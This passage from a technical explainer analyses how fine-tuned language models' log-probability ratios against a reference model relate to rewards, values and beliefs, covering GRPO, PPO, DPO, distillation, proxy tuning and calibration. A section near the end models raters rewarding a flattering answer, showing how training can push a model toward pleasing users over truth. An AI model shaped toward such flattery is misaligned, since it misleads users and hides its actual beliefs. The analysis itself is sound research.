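With small steps, the updates add up to the soft value over training. The advantages of the tokens in a response sum to its reward minus the average reward, so each small step changes the response's log-probability by the right amount. Large steps break this match because the rescaling constants differ between contexts. Zhang shows that, for a single step, the token updates multiply to the soft optimum for whole responses if and only if the rescaling constants add up to the same total along every response. Even with small steps, the logits reflect a mixture of two rewards if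 developers replace the reward model halfway through training.

Ordinary gradient ascent departs further from the formula. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy with one adjustable logit per response and no penalty. The log-ratio of two responses then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

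The extra factors *p_i* and *p_j* make common responses grow faster than rare ones of equal quality. Suppose a model writes one right answer 60% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. By the time this rule has cut the wrong answer to 1%, the odds between the two right answers have risen from 3:1 to about 10:1. The soft optimum would leave them at 3:1. Reading log(π/π_ref) as value would therefore make the more common answer look better, although both earned the same reward.

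Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the response occurs. Without a KL penalty, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards, so the gap between two responses' log-probabilities would measure the ratio of their rewards rather than the difference.

### Verifiable rewards and a vanishing penalty

Developers who use verifiable rewards often set β close to zero or omit the KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO without a KL term as common practice.

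A small β makes the soft optimum very sensitive to differences in reward. At β = 0.001, the soft optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a response with reward 1 against one with reward 0.99 by about 22,000. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, whatever β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes from these two facts that common settings define a target distribution with little variety, so loss of diversity is the expected result of correct optimization rather than a failure of the optimizer. As a remedy, the paper raises the rewards of good but rare responses until the target gives all good responses the same probability. The log-ratios of a model trained this way would include a bonus for rarity as well as the original reward.

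As β approaches zero, the soft optimum approaches the reference model restricted to the best responses. In the example with two right answers, this limit is a split of 75% and 25%. At exactly zero, any policy confined to the best responses is optimal, including one that gives the two answers 50% each or always writes the same one. Which of these policies training reaches depends on the starting point, the update rule and the samples. The log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one have no finite optimum, so they mostly reflect how long training ran. A large drop in a response's probability may still show that it scored badly, but not how badly.

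β can also differ between prompts. Matrenok and colleagues study training for pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They prove that its optimum is the ordinary soft optimum with β replaced by

$$\beta_{eff} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where *p*\* is the success rate at the optimum. With *k* = 4, β_eff is 250β for a problem that the final model solves 90% of the time and 0.34β for one that it solves 10% of the time. The logits can still compare answers to the same prompt, but the same logit change represents very different amounts of reward on an easy problem and a hard one.

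### Clipping, normalization and missing samples

PPO and GRPO also modify the advantages and updates to keep training stable. With clipping, the loss stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction, commonly 20%, since the batch was sampled. A token with an advantage of 3 should gain three times as much log-probability as a token with an advantage of 1, but clipping may limit both to about the same gain.

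GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. On a problem with a 50% success rate, this turns the one-point difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers into 2. On a problem with a 1% success rate, the difference becomes 10. The KL penalty doesn't change, so the effective β is five times as large on the first problem as on the second, and on each problem it changes as the model improves. PPO implementations often normalize advantages too, usually across a whole batch.

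Training also can't reward a response that the model never samples. In the two-step example, the best response has a probability of 5% under the reference model, so a group of four samples misses it 81% of the time. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing about the right answer from that group. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, dropped the training problems that the reference model had failed in all eight attempts. This cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark. The logits may never reflect the high value of a right answer to problems like these.

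Finally, the network shares its parameters across contexts, so training on one prompt changes the logits on others, and there may be no parameter setting that matches π\* everywhere. In that case, the loss determines which approximation to π\* the model learns. Maximising penalised reward still minimises *D*_KL(π‖π\*), but Zhang shows that fitting log-ratios by least squares minimises the average squared value of log(π/π\*).

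### Training logits as values on purpose

At the soft optimum, a response's implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) equals its reward minus the prompt's value, *V*. Several recent methods fit this equation, or its token-level version, directly by minimizing a squared error. They differ mainly in how they get *V*.

ShiQ, the method of Clavier and colleagues, takes *V* from the logits. Let *v*(*s*) be the logarithm of the softmax's denominator in context *s*. For a reward *R* at the end of the response, the loss at position *t* is

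$$\Big( R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\big[v(s_t) - v_{ref}(s_t)\big] \Big)^2$$

where *y*_≥*t* is the rest of the response. In an ordinary model *v*(*s*) is arbitrary, but ShiQ trains it, and at the optimum β times the tuned logit minus the reference logit is *Q* itself, with no unknown constant. Including the whole remainder of the response also speeds up learning. A loss that linked only neighboring tokens would pass the final reward back by about one token per update.

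Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the far corner. Only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. DPO and another method trained on whole-path scores missed the intermediate one. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, ShiQ matched the best of the other methods on single responses to helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. It outperformed them on multi-turn function-calling tasks, where it could use the position of each reward.

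Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), use one squared error per response. After simplification, their loss is

$$\Big( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + v(x) - \frac{R}{\beta} \Big)^2$$

Only the prompt's *v* appears, so the logits' offsets in later contexts remain arbitrary. The method uses no critic, clipping or normalization. With four responses per prompt, TBRM raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, from 10.6% to 30.5%, compared with 28.9% for GRPO. Over six math benchmarks, TBRM averaged 45.4% and GRPO 44.1%. With one response per prompt, TBRM averaged 42.9%, compared with 41.9% for PPO, and used a third less memory. Yuan and colleagues prove a bound which implies that *D*_KL(π‖π\*) is at most twice the average error inside the brackets under either π or π\*, whichever average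 is larger in absolute value. A small error on training samples doesn't guarantee a small divergence, because those samples may not resemble responses from π\*.

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) estimates *V* with an extra output of the network. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, define

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a \mid s)} + V(s)$$

and minimise (*Q* − *G*)², where the target *G* combines observed rewards with the network's own estimates of later values. The policy is soft-optimal for the network's own *Q* from the start of training, so this match is no evidence that the learned values are accurate.

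KLQ is also closely related to PPO. Brown and colleagues prove that fully minimising KLQ's loss in each round gives the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO, which replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards the previous policy and keeps the usual penalty towards the reference model. The added penalty has weight β(1 − α)/α, where α is the fraction of the estimated error that each update corrects. The experiments used α = 1, so this weight was zero. On summarisation and dialogue tasks with Pythia-1B, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards for similar divergence from the reference model. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty weight tested, but it judged only 32 prompts per dataset.

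Brantley and colleagues estimate *V* before training starts, in a method they call A\*-PO. They sample *N* responses from the reference model and compute

$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(r_i/\beta) \Big)$$

Training then minimises the squared difference between β log(π/π_ref) and *r* − *V̂*. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way for 11 hours scored 76.2% on MATH500, a competition math benchmark, against 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO after about 20 hours each. It also had the smallest divergence from the reference model, at 0.078 against 0.133 for PPO and 0.172 for GRPO.

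In practice, however, they used β = 0.5 to estimate *V* and β = 0.001 in the loss. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, the estimate *V̂* is about 0.72, so fitting the target would require the log-probability of every right response to rise by about 283. No policy can do this, because the total probability of the right responses can at most double, which means their log-probabilities can't all rise by more than log 2, or 0.69. Because β log(π/π_ref) is tiny for realistic changes in the policy, the loss mostly raises or lowers the log-probabilities of responses in proportion to *r* − *V̂*, as an ordinary policy gradient with a fixed baseline would.

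### How far trained models are from the soft optimum

The soft optimum π\* for a small β can be far from the reference model, so a small divergence from the reference doesn't show that a model is close to π\*. Accuracy gives a rough check of closeness. Brantley and colleagues applied A\*-PO to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Before training, 21.3% of the model's attempts succeeded, and it solved 60% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. At β = 0.001, the soft optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would solve those problems almost every time and average at least 60%.

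The trained model averaged 29.2%, while PPO and GRPO reached 30.9% and 30.0%. These were test problems, so imperfect generalization may explain part of the gap, and the mismatched values of β may explain more. But the logits are clearly on the wrong scale for the stated β. If we treat the benchmark as a single problem, A\*-PO raised the log-odds of success by 0.42. Multiplying that by β implies that a right answer is worth 0.0004 points more than a wrong one, but the actual difference in reward was 1.

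## What subtracting the reference model's logits recovers

A model that is far from its soft optimum may rank responses correctly even if its logits imply rewards of the wrong size. Researchers extract that ranking by comparing the tuned model with its reference model token by token.

For a soft-optimal model, subtracting the reference model's log-probability for a token from the tuned model's and multiplying by β gives the soft advantage, *Q* − *V*. Both models are given the same context, with the same chat formatting and a temperature of 1. The calculation uses log-probabilities because raw logits would leave an arbitrary constant in each context, and these constants would add up along a response.

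If the whole reward *R* comes at the end, the advantages of the tokens written so far add up to *V*(*s*) − *V*(*x*), the change in value since the prompt. Over the complete response they add up to *R* − *V*(*x*), so we can use the totals to rank responses to the same prompt by reward. If β is unknown, we can still rank the responses but can't determine the size of their rewards.

The subtraction gives a number for any two models with the same vocabulary. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) warns that the identity behind the subtraction does not mean training maximized a fixed reward, since the implicit reward changes with every update. Experiments are needed to determine whether the number tracks a reward that developers used.

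### Subtracting the base model instead

A researcher who lacks the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint may subtract the base model. The result then contains a second term:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{base}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{ref}} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_{base}}$$

Subtracting the base model's logits instead of the reference model's adds a term that measures how much supervised fine-tuning changed the token's probability, so the demonstrators' habits count as reward. Suppose the base model opens a reply with "Sure" 1% of the time, supervised fine-tuning raises this to 40%, and reinforcement learning lowers it to 30%. With β = 0.1, subtracting the true reference model, which is the supervised fine-tuned one, gives −0.03, correctly showing that the reward disfavored "Sure". Subtracting the base model gives +0.34.

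The larger number measures the combined effect of all the fine-tuning. The tuned model is also soft-optimal relative to the base model, for a reward that adds β log(π_ref/π_base) to the original one. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports the same dependence in simulated robots, where changing the reference policy made the recovered rewards work better on some tasks and worse on others.

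### Why the tuned model's own ranking is a poor guide

Leaving out the subtraction gives much worse results. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measures how often preference-tuned models give the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On common preference datasets, most models did so less than 60% of the time. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four well-known open models scored 40–42%, partly because people tend to prefer longer responses and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Averaging over the tokens raised the scores to 53–54%.

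These figures are not evidence against the subtraction, because the tuned model's probability still includes everything that made a response likely before training. Suppose the rejected response is e²⁰ times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, which takes an average log-probability gap of only 0.4 per token over 50 tokens. With β = 0.1, a DPO margin of 1 means that the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly and give the chosen response a 73% probability of being preferred. But the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely under the tuned model. The chosen response becomes the more likely one only when the margin exceeds 2.

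Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. The margins of most pairs grew steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the model had corrected less than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. They also calculated that, for the four models on AlpacaFarm, exact optimization at a middling β would reach a soft optimum that ranks at least 93% of pairs correctly by probability alone. The gap is further evidence that released models are far from soft-optimal, though its size depends on β and on how the calculation treats unanimous raters.

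The difference can even contain a preference for outputs that the model cannot generate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route visited every vertex once and returned to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, yet the model never generated a valid route. To produce a reward margin of δ, the probability of valid routes needs to rise by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), and a tiny probability is still tiny after that increase.

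### How well the totals rank responses

The natural alternative to this implicit reward is an explicit reward model, which replaces the network's last layer with one that outputs a single score for the whole response. If developers train both from the same language model on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, any difference in accuracy comes from how each computes its reward.

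Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this comparison with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, it won more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. They also used each reward to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The model trained with the explicit reward had a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit reward.

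Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and separated changes of wording from changes of subject:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
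| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Random guessing scores 50%, so on held-out chat the implicit rewards recovered a little under three-fifths of the explicit model's advantage over guessing. Lin and colleagues found a near-tie in the same situation, so the models and training settings evidently matter. The implicit rewards did better when chat-trained models judged math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

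Preference labels are noisy, so neither model could reach 100% on chat. A cleaner test compares the totals with a reward whose value is known. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports this comparison for log-ratio models trained on the final scores of conversations. Within groups of responses to one prompt, the totals and the true scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.5 to 0.75. Ignoring ties, they put 75% to 88% of pairs in the same order. Those models kept learning from fresh responses, which is about the most favorable case. Their developers also trained them specifically to score responses, so the result does not show that an ordinary chatbot's log-ratios would do as well.

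### Why wording affects the implicit reward

At the soft optimum, two responses with the same reward have the same implicit reward, however they are worded. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, usually scoring rewordings of "I agree" below rewordings of "I disagree".

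The cause is how a training step affects other responses. In an explicit model, a step raises the score of any response whose internal representation resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so paraphrases of the chosen response tend to score higher too. In an implicit model, the step raises the probability of particular tokens, which takes probability from the other tokens that could appear in the same place. A synonym is a likely alternative, so raising the probability of one wording can lower that of the other. Lowering the probability of a rejected response's wording has the opposite effect on its synonyms.

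The simplest case is a one-token response with the network's internal representations held fixed. The difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities is then the difference between two logits, because the softmax denominators cancel. Training changes only the stored vectors of tokens that occur in the pairs. If neither "yeah" nor "nope" appears in the training data, their relative reward doesn't change, even if the model learns to prefer "yes" to "no". Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. Real networks also update their representations, which could help, but the implicit models still failed in the paraphrase experiment, which allowed those updates.

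When the log-ratio is read as a value, a low score may reflect an unfamiliar phrase rather than a bad answer. Writing the same answer in several ways and seeing whether the total log-ratios agree is a useful check.

### Partial responses and single tokens

If partial sums measure changes in value, they should identify promising openings before the response is finished. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) builds a search on this idea. A supervised fine-tuned model writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. The search scores them by the log-ratio between a DPO model and its reference, keeps the top 32 and samples four continuations of each. It repeats this until the responses are complete, and an explicit reward model picks the final answer. GPT-4 compared the results with the best of 128 independent responses, chosen by the same reward model using roughly the same amount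 of compute.

With a limit of 384 tokens, the search won 61.5% of these comparisons when it scored openings by the log-ratio. It won 21.7% when it used the DPO model's log-probabilities alone, and 22.0% when those were averaged over length. Scoring openings with the explicit reward model was only slightly better than independent sampling, because that model had been trained only on complete responses. So the log-ratio contained information about unfinished text that was not available from the tuned model or the reward model alone, at least for openings of about 96 tokens.

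The experiment also partly tests subtraction against a known reward, because the DPO model had learned from preferences that this same reward model generated. If subtraction had recovered the reward exactly, the log-ratio and the reward model would have made the same choices among 128 finished responses. GPT-4 judged the log-ratio's choices better than the reward model's when responses were limited to 192 tokens, but much worse when the limit was 384.

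Finer divisions of credit are less reliable. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested whether log-ratios could locate mistakes in step-by-step math solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, a DPO reward scored 27.8 out of 100, and a log-ratio model trained on right and wrong final answers scored 25.4. They then trained a third log-ratio model to predict, at every token, whether the solution would end correctly, using the partial sum divided by the length so far. It scored 39.1. When the three models chose among complete solutions, their scores were much closer: 25.1%, 26.3% and 28.1%. The log-ratio can therefore represent step values better than it does after ordinary training, which constrains only the total.

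For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the most direct evidence is less encouraging. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at five points, sampled new continuations from each point, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate. The resulting update had a cosine of 0.84 with an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. An update based on log π − log π_ref had a cosine of −0.01 with the same estimate, no better than randomly shuffled credits.

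These cosines exclude any part of an update that reweighting whole solutions could produce, so they depend only on how credit is divided within a solution. Because the soft advantage also includes future KL penalties, even a soft-optimal model may not reach a cosine of 1, but its credits should still score higher than shuffled ones. The log-ratio served only as a control here, in four probes of one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

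Singh and colleagues also found that accurate credit does not guarantee better training. With a small weight on the sampled credits, models ended within three percentage points of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, and with a large weight they ended 12.4 points lower. Training gains are an unreliable measure of whether token rewards are correct, so the improvement Zhong and colleagues got from using DPO's token rewards in PPO is weaker evidence for the value reading than it first appears.

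### Moving the difference to another model

The difference in logits can also help train another model. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, used a large DPO model and its reference to teach a smaller student. The student writes a response, and at each position the loss is lower when the student puts more probability on tokens that DPO made more likely in the large model. The loss also includes a supervised term on good responses to preserve basic skills.

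To test the effect of the subtraction, other students were trained to favor whatever the DPO teacher considered likely, without subtracting the reference model's logits. These students won 31.6% of comparisons against students trained with the difference at 500 million parameters, 36.6% at 1.8 billion and 46.2% at 7 billion. The difference was evidently a better teaching signal than the teacher's probabilities, especially for the smallest student. This result doesn't require the difference to measure advantages accurately, since subtraction would also help just by removing habits the teacher had before DPO.

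Proxy tuning transfers the difference without training. While a large untuned model writes, the method adds the difference between a small tuned model and its reference to the large model's logits:

$$\pi_{new}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{large}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a \mid s)}$$

This would be the large model's soft optimum if both models had the same advantages. But a token's value depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, and a larger model may be more likely to continue well. In the two-step example, suppose the large model also begins with A half the time but then writes the better continuation 50% of the time instead of 10%. At β = 1, its soft optimum would write A with probability 0.61. With the small models' difference added, it writes A with probability only 0.38, because A was usually a bad start for the small reference model. After A, it writes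 the better continuation 88% of the time, which matches the soft optimum because the reward immediately follows that choice.

We can avoid this problem by sampling complete responses from the large model and weighting each one by π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*), which again gives A 0.61. The total difference over a response contains only the reward and a constant for the prompt, whereas the difference for an early token also depends on the abilities of the model it came from.

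### Reconstructing the reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning is another option when the models can be sampled but their probabilities are hidden. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried it on models whose training reward they knew. They used PPO to make two small Pythia models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned models with toxic outputs from the originals, and trained a linear layer on a frozen language model to score the non-toxic outputs higher.

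On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the reconstructed rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% for the 410-million-parameter one. Retraining the original models on these rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward had. But the reconstructed rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the training reward, so they must have differed from that classifier's rewards. Several equally accurate reconstructions also gave the same sentences scores of very different sizes.

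The pairing helps explain the high accuracy. The researchers sorted the outputs by toxicity before fitting the reward, so the method could learn what toxic text looks like without recovering what PPO had rewarded. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the relevant property first. Subtracting log-probabilities doesn't require that guess. The same experiment could test the subtraction directly by computing β log(π/π_ref) for fresh responses from the PPO model and comparing the totals with the toxicity classifier's scores, separately for each prompt.

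## How a belief about the answer enters a fine-tuned model's logits

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the fine-tuned model's gives, at best, the difference in value between two answers. The value of an answer to a factual question depends partly on how likely the answer is to be true, so a soft-optimal model's logits contain its belief in a form we can derive. The formulas and numbers below come from the theory, not from experiments on trained models.

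### Two answers and a reward for the true one

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and exactly one is true. Given the model's information, A is true with probability *p*. The response is a single token, and the reward is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one. The expected reward is then *p* for answering A and 1 − *p* for answering B.

As GX-Chen and colleagues show, the soft-optimal log-odds of any two responses are the reference log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. The difference here is *p* − (1 − *p*), so

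$$\log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

The expected reward replaces the actual reward because the model has to answer without knowing which answer is true. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result, with an action's expected payoff in the exponent.

Suppose the belief *p* is 0.7 and the reference model also answers A 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85. At β = 1, the reward adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and the tuned model answers A with probability 0.777. At β = 0.1, the reward adds 4, and the same belief gives a probability of 0.992.

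The added term is linear in the probability the forecaster gives to A. When that probability rises from 99% to 99.99%, the forecaster's log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2. At β = 0.1, the added term rises only from 9.8 to 9.998, because answering A earns almost as much reward at 99% as at 99.99%.

With more than two answers, the log-odds of any pair shift by the difference between their probabilities, divided by β. If the model gives three of the options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the reward multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 7.4, and the odds of the second over the third by the same factor, although the ratios between the probabilities are 5:3 and 3:1.

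### Why the belief isn't a logarithm

An answer can be assigned a probability of being correct even though a checker gives it the same verdict every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability of being right is 0 or 1 once the model has answered, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain.

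*p* can be pictured with ten questions that the model can't tell apart, where A is the right answer to seven. If the model could tell them apart, the soft optimum at β = 0.1 would raise the log-odds of A by 10 on those seven and lower them by 10 on the other three. Since it can't, it has to make the same change on all ten, and the best single change is the average, +4.

Under other training methods, the same uncertainty can change the logits by a different amount. Suppose developers sample answers from the reference model, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. The reference model answers A on 70% of the questions and A is right on 70% of them, so 49% of the samples are correct A answers and 9% are correct B answers. The fine-tuned model answers A with probability 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. Its log-odds for A have risen by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that A is right,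 and this increase doesn't depend on β.

Suppose every DPO pair consists of answers A and B, A is true in 70% of the pairs, and the rater always prefers the true answer. A then wins 70% of the comparisons, and the loss is lowest when the margin, β times the change in the log-odds of A over B, equals log(0.7/0.3).

| Training | Added to the reference log-odds | P(A) for *p* = 0.7, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
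| Reinforcement learning on correctness | (2*p* − 1)/β | 99.2% |
| DPO on true–false pairs | log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | 84.5% |

RLHF can resemble either of the first two rows, depending on the reward model. A reward model that can't distinguish the ten questions learns a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), and training produces the same policy as DPO. If the reward model instead scores answers by whether they are true, the reward varies from question to question, and the policy averages it as in the first row.

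### Working back to the belief

The formula also runs in reverse, as it did in the derivation of DPO. For a reward of 1 or 0, that gives

$$2p - 1 = \beta \times (\text{tuned log-odds} - \text{reference log-odds})$$

At β = 0.1 the log-odds rose by 4, so 2*p* − 1 = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and *p* = 0.7. At β = 1 they rose by 0.4, which also gives *p* = 0.7.

The reference model's probabilities don't have to match its belief. In the earlier example of a popular misconception, a good base model puts 71% on a false "yes" that it believes with probability 2%. If this model is the reference and β = 0.1, the reward lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 9.6, and the tuned model says "yes" 0.02% of the time. Neither 71% nor 0.02% is close to the belief, but the difference between the two models' log-odds gives exactly 2%. A strong enough penalty can also preserve the misconception. By GX-Chen and colleagues' condition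 for two responses to be equally likely, the tuned model still favors "yes" whenever β is above 1.07.

To recover the belief, we need to know the reward, β and the reference model that training used, and the tuned model has to be close to its soft optimum. In the example with *p* = 0.7 and β = 0.1, one mistake at a time has these effects:

| What goes wrong | Recovered belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
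| The researcher takes β to be 0.2 | 0.90 |
| A right answer earned 2 points, not 1 | 0.90 |
| The researcher subtracts a base model that says A half the time | 0.74 |
| Training stopped when P(A) reached 95% | 0.60 |
| Training used GRPO's form of the KL penalty and reached its own optimum | 0.59 |

Even a published β may not be enough to work out the model's belief. Brantley and colleagues used two values, 0.5 and 0.001. If the log-odds had risen by 4, a β of 0.5 would give a belief of 1.5, which is impossible, and a β of 0.001 would give 0.502.

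The smaller β is, the closer the model has to be to the soft optimum for the belief to be recovered accurately. A policy's shortfall in penalized reward is β times its divergence from the soft optimum, so when β is small, a policy can lose very little reward even if its log-odds are far from optimal. At β = 0.01, the soft-optimal log-odds in the example are about 41. A model that stops at P(A) = 99% has log-odds of only 4.6 and loses just 0.0035 points of penalized reward, but the belief recovered from it is 0.52. A true belief of 0.9 would also give 0.52 if training stopped at the same place, so the tuned model no longer contains the difference between the two beliefs.

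A small β also magnifies the effect of rewards that the researcher doesn't know about. If A earns an extra 0.05 points for being shorter, its odds rise by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by a factor of about 150 at β = 0.01. A small β also makes it impractical to estimate the log-odds by sampling answers, because B would appear about once in 130 answers at β = 0.1 but once in 5 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.01. A researcher with access to the logits can still read B's small probability, but it may not be accurate.

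Some policies can't reach the soft optimum however long they train. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where the reward is 1 if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. Nine sequences earn the reward, and the soft optimum would keep the reference model's proportions among them. At β = 0.1, the trained policy instead put 97% of its probability on one sequence, which repeats the same token three times. Someone who subtracted the reference model's log-probabilities would wrongly conclude that this sequence had a much higher value than the other eight.

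### A bonus for the flattering answer

Now suppose the user hopes the answer is B, and raters give B a bonus of 0.5 points for pleasing the user, whether or not B is true. The model still believes A with probability 0.7, so A is still worth 0.7, but B is now worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of A are 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, and P(A) is 0.462.

The subtraction gives −0.1, which is the correct difference in value. But a researcher who assumes that raters rewarded only truth would set it equal to 2*p* − 1 and get a belief of 0.45. A model that held that belief and had a purely factual reward would show the same change in log-odds, so that change alone can't determine both the belief and the bonus.

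If the researcher knows the bonus, adding it back gives −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, which recovers the right belief. A second prompt in which the user hopes for A instead might also help. The value difference there is (0.7 + 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.9, and averaging it with −0.1 cancels the bonus and gives 0.4. Averaging works only if the bonus is the same size in both prompts and the model doesn't treat the user's hopes as evidence about the truth.

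Raters can also be wrong about the facts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives each response a probability of being acceptable and analyzes RLHF on the assumption that the reward equals this probability. The exponent then contains the probability of acceptance. If 70% of raters accept a false "yes" and 30% accept "no", subtracting the second probability from the first gives 0.4, the same as for a model that is 70% sure of "yes". A model whose own information indicates that "yes" is false would also give 0.4 if it has learned what raters accept.

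### Why a single temperature repairs only part of the distortion

A common way to recalibrate a tuned model is to raise its temperature, which divides all its log-odds by *T*. This needs neither the reward nor the reference model. Suppose that the reference model is calibrated, so that its log-odds are *L* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When *p* is near 0.5, *L* is approximately 2(2*p* − 1), and we can substitute *L*/2 for 2*p* − 1 in the formula:

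$$\text{tuned log-odds} = L + \frac{2p-1}{\beta} \approx L\left(1 + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

Near an even split, then, fine-tuning stretches the log-odds by a constant factor, and a temperature equal to that factor undoes it. The factor is 1.5 at β = 1 and 6 at β = 0.1. But *L* grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, while the added term can't exceed 1/β. The actual stretch is therefore smaller for confident beliefs, and the same temperature overcorrects them. At β = 0.1:

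| Belief | Tuned P(A) | P(A) after dividing by 6 | Temperature that would be exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 59.9% | 5.9 |
| 70% | 99.2% | 69.2% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 99.996% | 84.5% | 4.6 |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 91.7% | 3.1 |

A single temperature fitted to a whole test set depends on how many of the questions are easy for the model. If many are easy, the fitted temperature would be lower, and the model would remain overconfident on the hard ones.

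The overcorrection is worse if the reference model gave both answers equal probability instead of being calibrated. The tuned log-odds are then (2*p* − 1)/β, and the temperature that corrects probabilities near 50% is 1/(2β). After this correction, no answer can have a probability above 88%, whatever β is and however close *p* is to 1.

For DPO on true–false pairs with a calibrated reference model, the soft-optimal log-odds are exactly *L*(1 + 1/β), so at β = 0.1 a single temperature of 11 would restore calibration for every belief. How well temperature scaling works on a real model therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and must be measured separately from this algebra.

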